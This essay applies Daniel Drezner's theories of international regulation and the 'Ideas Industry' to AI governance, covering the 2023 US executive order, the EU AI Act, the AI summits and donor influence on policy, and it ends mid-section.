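# Daniel Drezner on AI regulation in the United States and abroad

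## Who is Daniel Drezner, and what has he written about AI?

Daniel W. Drezner is an American political scientist who studies how governments regulate the world economy. He is academic dean and Distinguished Professor of International Politics at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. He previously worked as an international economist at the US Treasury. Specialists know him mainly for *All Politics Is Global* (2007), which argues that the governments with the largest markets decide the rules of international business. He also writes a newsletter, Drezner's World, which he describes as "a bunch of unedited stuff" about international relations, American politics, popular culture and much else. It had reached 665 issues by spring 2026, according to its directory listing on Reletter.

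His work is relevant to three government initiatives on AI. In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write standards and rules for AI and requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to their risk and sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. Governments and AI companies have also met at a series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The summits have produced declarations and voluntary commitments but no binding rules.

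*The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, singled out the use of executive action, in contrast with the EU's legislation, as perhaps the order's defining feature. That difference soon mattered because Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, while undoing the EU's AI Act would take another EU law.

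Drezner's traceable writing on AI is small in volume and mostly informal:

- 2019: an academic article on technological change and international relations, from before the arrival of ChatGPT.
- Start of the autumn 2023 semester: *How ChatGPT Has Not Changed My Plans for This Fall*, a newsletter post about student essays.
- October 2025: a response to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in the journal *Asia Policy*, as part of a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), by Drezner, Wei and colleagues.
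- October or November 2025: *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post. It cites the October issue of *Asia Policy* as the latest one, and it is missing from the newsletter's list of posts from 21 November onward.
- 29 August 2026: *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, a newsletter post about two op-ed writers who used AI.

None of these takes AI regulation as its subject.

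The 2023 post is the most dismissive of the five. Corey Robin, a political scientist at Brooklyn College, had worried that a student who could merely recognise a good essay could now get ChatGPT to produce one. Jonathan Zimmerman of the University of Pennsylvania had decided to let students choose whether to use AI, while advising them against it. Drezner leaned toward Zimmerman's approach. His own students were adults paying for graduate courses, and he believed that those who understood the material least were the most likely both to rely on AI and to miss its errors. He could not dismiss what he called the "garbage in, garbage out" theory of AI, and he wondered whether flawed output would make later systems worse. He also quoted, with approval, the critic Freddie deBoer's attack on media coverage of AI. DeBoer's example was a passage in which Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman compared AI's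 arrival to the Big Bang.

Drezner left himself room to change his mind if AI improved, and he has since done so. By August 2026 he was calling AI an "extremely useful tool" for academic work, though also a tempting shortcut. His 2023 post, written weeks before Biden signed the executive order, judged the chatbots available then and does not represent his current view of AI.

### The bubble and the technology underneath it

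By late 2025 Drezner's interest had moved from the classroom to the economy. "Three Readings" recommends three pieces, ordered from the nearest consequences to the most distant. The first concerns whether investment in AI had become a bubble. He cited the economist Brad DeLong, who thought the US economy would probably be in recession without the optimism about AI. He added that a growing share of the investment was financed with debt, which raised questions about credit markets.

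The reading was a *Financial Times* column by Gillian Tett. The newspaper calculated that ten loss-making AI start-ups had a combined valuation of close to $1 trillion, and that venture capitalists had put $161 billion into AI that year. Tett was more troubled by deals among OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and Broadcom in which suppliers helped to finance their own customers. These tangled finances reminded Tett of the links between banks and insurers before the crash of 2008.

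In a brief comment of his own, Drezner pointed out that Tett did not think AI worthless. He argued that almost every asset bubble in financial history likewise began with a real change in the value of some underlying asset, and that trouble came when people overreacted. On this view, a crash in AI shares would be little evidence about whether AI matters, and he thought the underlying value important to remember "especially if the bubble does pop." He offered no cases in support, no way to tell how far prices have overshot, and no advice to governments about what to do before or after a crash.

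### Why he thinks politicians would act too late

AI's underlying value matters to Drezner because it could change the balance of power between countries. He wrote that strategists widely regard AI as the most significant general purpose technology in decades, meaning one that, like electricity, can raise productivity across most of an economy. The country best placed to exploit it might become the world's leading power. Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is about how that happens, and its publisher, Princeton University Press, presents its findings as bearing directly on AI and the rivalry between the United States and China.

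Earlier scholars had mostly asked which country led innovation in the most advanced industries, or "leading sectors". Ding asks which country spreads a new technology fastest through all its other industries. He argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because machine tools and American manufacturing methods spread widely through its economy, even though it had not mastered leading sectors such as chemicals. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy. Ding's theory favours the United States over China in AI, because he judges it better placed to spread computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy.

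Drezner found much of this persuasive, and thought that the prediction about China alone made the book worth attention. But he called his response "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions", and the objection that he later chose to reprint in "Three Readings" runs as follows:

1. A general purpose technology raises productivity only after a long delay. The economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn, had argued that a single sector can take a generation to make the best use of a new technology. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains showed up only in the 1990s.
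2. If Ding is right, shifts in power follow from those productivity gains. They are therefore under way decades before they actually happen.
3. A government that wanted to alter the outcome would have to act during those early decades.
4. No politician has an incentive to do so. Such a horizon, Drezner wrote, lies beyond "even the most far-sighted policymakers."
5. A leading power can therefore follow the best available grand strategy and still lose its position, because another country has adopted the technology more quickly.

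Drezner accepts the delay in the first step. He objects that the theory leaves policymakers with a problem they cannot act on, but he does not claim that the theory is false.

Drezner saw two further weaknesses in Ding's book that make the problem worse. Ding gives no way to recognise a general purpose technology in advance, so a government does not know which one to prepare for. If green technology turned out to spread more widely than AI, Drezner noted, it would probably need different institutions to spread it. He also called the book "devoid of politics" because Ding says little about trade-offs, although even a burst of productivity creates winners and losers, and the losers may resist.

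Drezner's argument depends most on its fourth step, which he asserts without evidence. Ding's own history provides grounds for an objection. Britain's trade associations supported a large class of engineers during the first industrial revolution, and nothing in Drezner's summary suggests that anyone did this to win a contest for power decades later. A government can pay for technical training because employers want it now, and gain the long-run advantage as a by-product. Two other contributors to the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Ding's book. They thought it clearly showed that policymakers should invest for the long term in education, institutions and the workforce. Yet they do not explain why an elected politician would put that ahead of something quicker, and one of their examples supports Drezner. They argue that Ding's theory should have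 taken into account political barriers to diffusion, such as efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy, which they regard as a possible general purpose technology.

Drezner does not apply this reasoning to AI regulation, so extending it to far-sighted AI policy is an inference. If politicians have little reason to act on effects that are decades away, such policy should be rare when its costs come now and its benefits go to a later government. Examples would include retraining a workforce and building up a regulator before the first serious accident.

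The executive order gives this mixed support. Biden signed it eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a government acted long before AI had spread through the economy. But the order lasted less than fifteen months. That looks like a failure to sustain a long-term policy, although partisan disagreement explains it at least as well as short time horizons do.

Drezner was also writing about a different subject, growth and national power, where the delay comes from the slow spread of a technology through workplaces. A dangerous AI model could cause harm before that spread happens, and a safety rule could prove useful within one presidential term. His argument therefore applies more readily to policies for skills and adoption than to rules on model safety.

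### AI as a way of governing

Drezner's source on the longest-lasting consequences was "AI as Governance", an essay by Henry Farrell in the *Annual Review of Political Science*. Farrell is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. He, Drezner and Abraham Newman edited a 2021 book on how states use economic networks to coerce one another.

The title refers to AI as an instrument of governing, not to the laws that govern AI. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies all help large numbers of people coordinate, and Farrell wants to know how AI will change each of them. In the passage that Drezner quotes, Farrell concedes that AI's benefits may be limited, that its flaws may prove irredeemable, or that political opposition may stop it. But new social technologies seldom have dramatic effects at once, especially when organisations must change to use them, so a lack of upheaval in the first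 years proves little. Drezner discusses the same delay in Ding's work and sees it as a reason to expect that politicians will do nothing, while Farrell sees it as a reason for scholars to start work now. Farrell writes that political scientists do not regularly think hard about how technology affects government and democratic representation, and that this "has to change."

Drezner responded to this with "Amen," and in a footnote he recommended the challenge to doctoral students looking for a dissertation topic. He had also remarked that US leaders were already relying on "crude AI tools" to inform their decisions, and asked what it would mean for politics if they continued. So he endorsed a research programme, but did not predict its findings or say that governments should restrict their own use of AI in the meantime.

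### The initiatives he has not written about

There is no known post or column by Drezner about the October 2023 executive order, the Paris summit, the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, or the argument over slowing AI development that began in September 2026.

These events were well known, and some fall within his field. The order came out in the same week as the Bletchley Park summit, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* called it a big week for AI regulation, "or at least, the idea of it." In Paris, Vice President JD Vance rebuked Europe, warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025) described his warning as part of a widening rift over the technology. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the closing declaration. John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris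 AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought their refusal was perhaps more significant than the declaration itself.

In 2026 the conflict moved inside the United States. A standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon over safety terms ended with the company being designated a national security supply chain risk. Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* called the designation legally dubious. That September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic called for slower development, while Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Drezner's school published a feature on the debate, *Who Gets to Govern AI?*, in which Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of international business, urged governments to step in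 because companies could not solve the problem alone. Drezner may not share his colleague's view.

Drezner doesn't mention the EU AI Act or the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi in the 2023 post, the response to Ding or "Three Readings". He also writes for magazines, and may well have commented on one of them there.

The gap is at least partly due to Drezner's choice of other subjects. None of the twelve post titles listed in *Drezner's World* from 21 November to mid-December 2025 mentions AI. The posts cover subjects such as Trump's national security strategy, diplomacy over Ukraine and the death of the director Rob Reiner. In *American Foreign Policy Horror Story* (2026), a post of 26 October, he told readers that he had lately concentrated on the midterm elections and neglected even foreign policy, partly to preserve his sanity and partly because a post needs a theme he can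 explain briefly. The closest thing to an analysis by Drezner of the order, the Act and the summits is therefore the general theory of regulation in his 2007 book, which he wrote without AI in mind.

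## Which governments set international rules, and what does that imply for the EU AI Act and the summits?

*All Politics Is Global* tries to explain why governments agree on common rules for some parts of the world economy and not for others. When Drezner wrote it, many scholars expected globalization to weaken governments. Some predicted a "race to the bottom", in which countries cut their standards to attract mobile capital. Others thought campaign groups would gain more say over the rules. In a 2007 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Drezner objected that such theories predict convergence, while rules on data privacy, stem cell research and genetically modified food still differed widely between countries.

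His own explanation begins with market size. He defines a great power as a government whose internal market is so large that others must take its rules into account. Companies that sell in many countries prefer to follow one set of rules, and they tend to choose those of their largest market. In 2007 Drezner counted two great powers, the United States and the EU. Each had a market of more than $10 trillion, and together they took 41% of world imports, according to Jonathan Bach's 2007 review of *All Politics Is Global*. He later added China. In *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*, a book chapter about online platforms, Drezner wrote that "any truly global economic governance now requires Chinese buy-in."

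Market size determines which governments have bargaining power. Their preferences depend on adjustment costs, the economic and political burden on a country's firms and citizens when its rules change to match another country's. Drezner starts from a simple coordination game, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that common rules are worth 10 to each of two governments, and that switching to the other's rules has an adjustment cost of 6. Each would rather switch, for a net gain of 4, than have no agreement, but would much prefer the other to switch, since it would then gain the full 10. Both therefore hurry to write their rules first, and they bargain over whose rules to adopt.

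If the cost of switching rises to 25, it exceeds the 20 the two governments would gain between them, so neither will switch, even if the other offers compensation. Drezner's example is the electrical socket. Travellers would benefit from a single design, but countries built their grids long ago, and replacing them would cost far more than all the adapters travellers use.

Drezner says the great powers have a "bargaining core" when some agreement would leave all of them better off than no agreement. He considers a bargaining core necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Bach pointed out that this strong claim rests on a small number of cases from two or three decades.

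### The four outcomes

In Drezner's theory, smaller countries cannot create or block effective rules, but they do affect what kind of agreement or disagreement results. He classifies these outcomes by how far the great powers disagree with one another and how far they disagree with everyone else.

| | Little conflict with other countries | Much conflict with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonized standards: common rules that most countries accept (technical management of the internet) | Club standards: a like-minded group sets the rules and presses others to follow (financial regulation after the crises of the 1990s) |
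| Great powers disagree | Rival standards: each great power has allies behind its own rules (genetically modified food) | Sham standards: rules agreed on paper but not enforced (internet content) |

The internet appears twice because Drezner found two different outcomes. On technical matters, he argued, the United States and the EU had much to gain from coordination and faced low adjustment costs. Developing countries could obstruct them at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, so the two powers handed the management of domain names to a new private body, ICANN. Drezner calls this forum-shopping, in which a great power that dislikes one organisation takes the matter to another. On privacy and speech, the adjustment costs were much higher because governments would have had to give up rules that their own citizens cared about, so he predicted national restrictions and empty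 global principles.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thought that Drezner's model worked "about 75-80% of the time" but did not fit the internet. Writing for the Internet Governance Project (2007), Mueller argued that researchers and private firms had made TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocol, the world standard against European opposition and with only partial American support. ICANN was an American initiative that Europe had little choice but to accept. When the EU later challenged American control of ICANN, the model implied that rival standards would emerge, but Europe never built a competing system because a split would have destroyed too much of the internet's value.

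Mueller's objection matters for AI because private developers can again establish a practice before governments agree on one. But governments can disagree about AI with less harm than they could about the domain name system. A second domain name system would have damaged the internet for everyone, whereas a company can sell one version of a chatbot in Europe and another in America.

### Where AI fits

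Drezner is not known to have placed AI in this table, so its placement here is an inference from his theory. His closest discussion is in the chapter on platforms, which covers the moderation of online content. He predicted sham governance there, with a few token global agreements, no enforcement and the real regulation left to national governments. He expected no substantive global rules on content moderation for a generation.

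For AI, the positions of the three great powers in late 2026 are roughly these:

- The United States opposes global rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
- The EU already has a binding law, and would like others to follow it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as positioning Europe "to play a leading role globally."
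- China wants international rules, preferably ones made at the United Nations. In Shenzhen Xi called for coordination on safety. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat this diplomacy as a bid for advantage, because a country that sets the standards can help its own companies to keep an edge abroad. That is the incentive to move first in Drezner's coordination game.

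There is plenty of conflict among the great powers, which leaves either rival or sham standards. Which of the two results depends on whether other countries have backed one great power's rules, and so far few have. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on "high-impact" systems, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. Many governments sign declarations with any willing country and decide for themselves whether and how to regulate at home.

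General rules on AI safety therefore fit the category of sham standards best, with rival standards a close second. Drezner also considered rival standards for online content, with China on one side and the rich democracies on the other. He thought even that unlikely, because American surveillance had alienated US allies and China's aggressive diplomacy had made other autocrats wary.

Some developments would change the verdict. If a sizeable group of countries adopted the EU's rules with real penalties, while another group adopted China's, AI would have rival standards. Club standards would require the United States, the EU and China to agree on an enforceable rule, such as compulsory testing of the most powerful models, and impose it on countries that objected. If the other countries accepted the rule willingly, the standards would be harmonized. An agreement between the United States and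 the EU alone could have produced club standards in 2007, but it would now form one side of a rivalry.

The United States and China have moved closer on a few points. On 26 September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military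 AI*, 2026). A promise with no means of checking it is still a sham standard in Drezner's sense. An agreed method of verification would be much better evidence of a bargaining core.

The answer also varies by subject. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Drezner found a similar split between the internet's technical standards and its content.

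One part of Drezner's theory suggests more agreement than this. He expects coordination to be hardest in mature industries whose firms and workers cannot easily move, because they fight hardest to keep the existing rules. AI is a young industry with few old rules to defend, so agreement should be easier now than after countries pass more laws that they want to keep. But AI also affects speech, privacy and military power, and governments have long been reluctant to compromise on those subjects.

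### The AI Act and the Brussels effect

The EU AI Act is the obvious candidate for a rule that spreads without any such agreement. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers, must meet requirements on safety and oversight. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and most have none.

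The Act covers any provider that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as well as foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has few of the leading AI developers, but it has the kind of market power that Drezner described, because those developers want to reach its hundreds of millions of consumers.

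Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues that such power can spread a rule around the world without a treaty or the US government's consent. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes how firms that want to sell in the EU follow its rules everywhere, because making one product that meets strict rules is cheaper than making several versions. Those firms may then lobby their own governments for similar laws, so that their foreign and domestic competitors face the same burden.

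In the platforms chapter, Drezner cites Bradford and accepts that a single dominant market with strict preferences can raise standards. If the dominant market prefers light regulation, it can lower them. Where no market dominates, he expects governments to bargain. His account and Bradford's therefore differ on whether the EU can act alone when the United States and China, with markets of similar weight, want something else.

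Bradford's mechanism works for AI only if it is difficult or expensive for a company to separate its European business from the rest, and often it isn't. An employer, for example, can use a hiring tool in Texas and switch it off in Germany. In July 2024 Meta said that it would withhold its coming multimodal models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment there. The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are harder to confine to Europe because a developer trains a model once and then sells it in many countries. If the Brussels effect works for AI, it should appear first with these models.

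Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. Signing shows that the EU market matters to these companies. But some of them had published safety policies before the code existed, so what they do outside Europe is weak evidence of European influence.

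The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so other governments do not yet have a complete, tested system to copy. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard came out only in October 2026. An amending law adopted in mid-2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as safety components, will follow in August 2028.

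How far the EU has retreated is debatable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time. The amending law also tightened the Act by adding the ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers a different pessimistic theory, in which governments that see AI as an arms race relax their rules at home and engage only weakly abroad. The EU's postponement fits this theory, but the new ban and the survival of the Act's structure fit it less well. Drezner's theory explains this mix somewhat better, because it predicts that a great power will keep the rules its domestic politics favours, whatever the others do, but will hesitate when its own firms complain of the cost. On the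 evidence so far, the EU can regulate foreign AI companies inside its market but has not persuaded the other great powers to regulate as it does.

### What the summits have produced

The AI summits brought all three great powers into one process. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the declaration's only binding commitment was a promise to meet again. In Seoul, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain rejected. The United States rejoined the other signatories in New Delhi, where more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives.

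None of these documents provides for inspectors or penalties. After the first two meetings, Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, urged governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments. The declarations are sham standards by Drezner's definition, and he also had doubts about company pledges. In *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (2007), another essay for Cato Unbound, he quoted research by Aaron Chatterji and Siona Listokin on voluntary codes of conduct. They warned that companies can "pick and choose" among such codes, and that a pleasant name will satisfy most consumers even if the code has no means of enforcement.

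American behaviour at the summits is harder to explain with this theory. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi, all within 28 months. The texts were non-binding, so complying would have cost American firms close to nothing each time. The president changed between Bletchley and Paris, while the changes between Paris and New Delhi were mainly in the text and the occasion. Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance, had noticed a similar difficulty in a reply to Drezner in Cato Unbound (2007). Florini observed that his argument depends on a single factor, adjustment costs, and attributed the American view of climate policy to the United States "or at least the current administration." It is hard to explain a position that changes with an election using a theory that derives it from the country's economic interests. Drezner's later chapter partly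 addresses this by arguing that populists dislike regulation by technical experts whatever it costs.

Defenders of the summits can reply that the process is too young to be judged on enforcement. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and other governments then created their own. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of these institutes, which has since run joint tests of AI models. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries assess the evidence on AI's risks. A regulator that later wanted to enforce a safety rule would need agreed tests and people able to run them. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by Brookings, likewise recommends expanding the existing range of institutions and standards bodies rather than consolidating them into one.

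This reply is persuasive about testing but weaker about restraint. Shared tests require little of governments, so they can expand even while the great powers disagree. A rule that stopped a company from releasing a profitable model would have real adjustment costs. Experience with joint testing could lower those costs a little, by giving governments a common measure of danger and sparing companies a different test in every country, but it would not remove them.

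The number of forums creates a further problem. In another 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, Drezner considered a world with more great powers and more organisations for them to choose among. He thought like-minded states could still cooperate, but he feared a "tragedy of the institutional commons" for problems that need everyone's cooperation, such as global warming and the prevention of pandemics. AI diplomacy already has the summits, the UN, the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing, so a government that dislikes a proposal in one of them can turn to another. This may do little harm to technical standards, but an agreement to control a dangerous model that anyone can copy across a border could fail if a single large country stayed out.

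## How much do companies and wealthy backers shape AI rules?

In *All Politics Is Global*, companies matter mainly through their own governments, because a rule's cost to a country's firms affects what that country's negotiators will accept. Twelve years later, Drezner turned to technology itself in *Technological change and international relations* (2019), an article about the past century.

One claim is that new technology changes world politics, and world politics in turn affects how fast technology advances. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed how the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with each other, and their rivalry led both to spend heavily on rockets and computers. The other is that every new technology redistributes wealth and disrupts society. It creates winners and losers, changes what they want, and gives them an opening to build new norms and organisations. They then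 fight over rules, among other things. Drezner's complaint in 2025 that Jeffrey Ding's book left out politics rests on much the same idea.

Drezner thinks the effects depend on the nature of the technology and how far the public sector drives the innovation. His main cases are nuclear weapons and the internet. He is not known to have applied this scheme to frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), so the last column of the table below is an inference. The table's descriptions of his two cases draw on general history.

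| | Nuclear weapons | The internet | Frontier AI (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drove development | Governments | The US government and universities, then private firms | Universities, then private firms |
| Cost of taking part | Enormous | Low for most users and firms | Enormous to train a leading model, low to use one |
| Main uses | Military | Mostly civilian | Both |
| Early rules | Treaties and inspections | Technical standards from engineers and firms | Company policies and some national laws |

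AI most resembles the internet in that private companies drive its development. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, the machine learning behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. AI is also a general purpose technology, with far broader uses than nuclear weapons. It resembles them mainly in that few developers can afford to train a leading model.

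That combination gives companies an advantage in any fight over rules. The US government owned the first nuclear weapons before anyone negotiated limits on them, but with AI, officials often have to ask a company what its newest model can do.

### Paying for ideas

Wealthy people can also influence policy by paying for the ideas that politicians hear. Drezner wrote about this in his 2017 book *The Ideas Industry*, whose title is his name for the market in policy ideas. In *The Ideas Industry in 2024*, he summarised the book's argument as three trends: falling trust in expertise, growing political polarization, and the rise of plutocrats with an interest in funding certain ideas. He wrote that new ideas now enter public debate more easily, but "bad ideas just don't die."

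Drezner's book distinguishes public intellectuals, who criticise a wide range of ideas, from "thought leaders", who promote one big idea of their own. Rich patrons tend to prefer thought leaders. *‘Thought Leaders’ and the Plutocrats Who Love Them*, a review of the book in The Nation, declared more starkly that the wealthy had taken over intellectual culture. Drezner has accepted the criticism that he diagnosed these trends but offered little remedy.

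In October 2023, two weeks before Biden's executive order, Drezner applied the idea to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had just published a 5,000-word manifesto in favour of technology. Andreessen was a patron who had become his own thought leader. In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Drezner agreed with him that technology raises productivity and that democracies need technological strength. He considered much of the manifesto true but not new, and said that Andreessen got "a few obvious things wrong."

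Drezner came closer to AI policy in "The winner's intellectual curse", his contribution to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum on technology billionaires (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025). He argued that these billionaires are driven by a wish to be taken seriously as thinkers as well as by self-interest. Many believe that they alone plan far enough ahead to save humanity from extinction. Elon Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and others have helped fund research centres on extinction risks, and many of these centres give AI priority over climate change. Drezner attributed this priority to a view that values future lives as much as present ones, so that even a small chance of extinction outweighs a more likely disaster that some people would survive.

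He also thought the billionaires seldom hear criticism and are prone to groupthink. He predicted a steady stream of policy based on "the dubious intellectual whims of technologists."

This is probably Drezner's most direct statement about wealth and AI policy, but he does not trace any AI rule to a donor. The billionaires also disagree about the policy that matters most here. Tallinn and Musk have funded work on the dangers of AI, while Andreessen argues in his manifesto that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder." Drezner attributes both positions to the same overconfident style of reasoning. Even if he is right, a government cannot follow both, so we cannot predict its rules just from knowing that donors have influence. The declaration at Bletchley Park also shows that billionaires are not the only people worried about extreme risks from AI.

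### The professor and the plutocrat

Drezner returned to the Ideas Industry in August 2026, in "The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI". The post compares two op-eds, written with AI, that criticize the Trump administration.

Ricardo Hausmann, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote a *Financial Times* column on tariffs that drew on more than 20 years of his own research into hidden returns on American investment abroad. The newspaper later disclosed in a note that AI had condensed a longer draft, a use its code of conduct forbids. Critics called the column "AI slop". Drezner considered the breach clearly unethical but was less sure how serious it was. He quoted Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who asked when an editing tool becomes a writing tool.

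The plutocrat was the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's intervention in the bond market in *The Wall Street Journal*. Druckenmiller replied "of course" when asked whether he had used AI, and compared it to using a calculator. Peck (2026) writes in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* that many finance commentators overlooked this or even praised it. The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said that what mattered was whether the argument was the author's own and whether he or she had the standing to make it.

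Drezner wrote that the Ideas Industry treated a professor's reliance on AI as "an unpardonable sin". His subtitle attributes the contrast with Druckenmiller's case to the "unequal terrain of the Ideas Industry." The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of wealth, because Hausmann broke his newspaper's rule, while the *Journal*'s opinion section had no objection to what Druckenmiller did. Druckenmiller was also open about it when asked. Still, Gigot's test favors people who already have standing, which a famous fortune helps to provide. The post is about who gets a hearing in public debate, and Drezner draws no lesson in it for AI regulation.

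### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order is a better place to look for influence on an actual rule. The usual charge is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated firms instead of the public. A rule that suits a company does not by itself prove capture. In a 2014 book on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss also require evidence that the industry itself pushed policy away from the public interest.

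The order mainly required companies to report information. Developers had to disclose their safety test results, their training plans and how they protected the finished model from theft. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, this requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times the outside estimates for GPT-4. Training a model of that size on Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

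Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, for the power to demand this information. Critics, including Republicans in Congress, thought he was stretching an emergency law. Federal agencies were responsible for most of the order's other work, and more than 50 of them received tasks. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order four months later.

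Suspicion of the large AI companies was already strong when Biden signed his executive order. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models for safety, so the order partly required what they had already offered to do. The day before the signing, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that exaggerated warnings would lead to rules that only a few companies could survive.

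The reporting threshold is good evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A captured rule normally burdens newcomers more than established firms, but this one burdened established firms more. A start-up spending $5 million on a model had nothing to report, and even a company above the threshold needed no licence to release its product. The order also told agencies to promote competition in AI.

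The exception was models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, for which the threshold was a thousand times lower, equivalent to about $140,000 on the same assumptions. That could cover small firms and university laboratories. In 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale exceeded it with a protein model. But the lower threshold reflected fear of biological weapons, and the companies that LeCun accused had little to gain from it.

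The evidence of influence by a wealthy backer is stronger. Politico reported in December 2023 that the research organisation RAND had helped to draft the order. That year RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This is close to the route that Drezner describes, in which a wealthy person funds an institute that then shapes policy. It doesn't prove that the funding influenced the order, because RAND has advised the government on defence since the 1940s and officials had other reasons to consult it. It also can't be called capture in the strict sense without evidence that the reporting duty served AI companies at the public's expense.

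Other wealthy people wanted the order repealed. Atal and colleagues estimate that technology billionaires donated nearly $400 million in the 2024 election. Andreessen backed Trump, whose party had promised to repeal the order. Donors may well have strengthened that promise. But Republicans had their own objections to Biden's rules, so the repeal alone does not show how much the donations mattered.

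### Restrictions after deregulation

The donors' success began to reverse in June 2026, which suggests that money had not bought control of AI policy. Early that month, Trump issued a new order that kept oversight very light, providing for tests of AI models only if their developers volunteered. About two weeks later, the administration restricted Anthropic's models.

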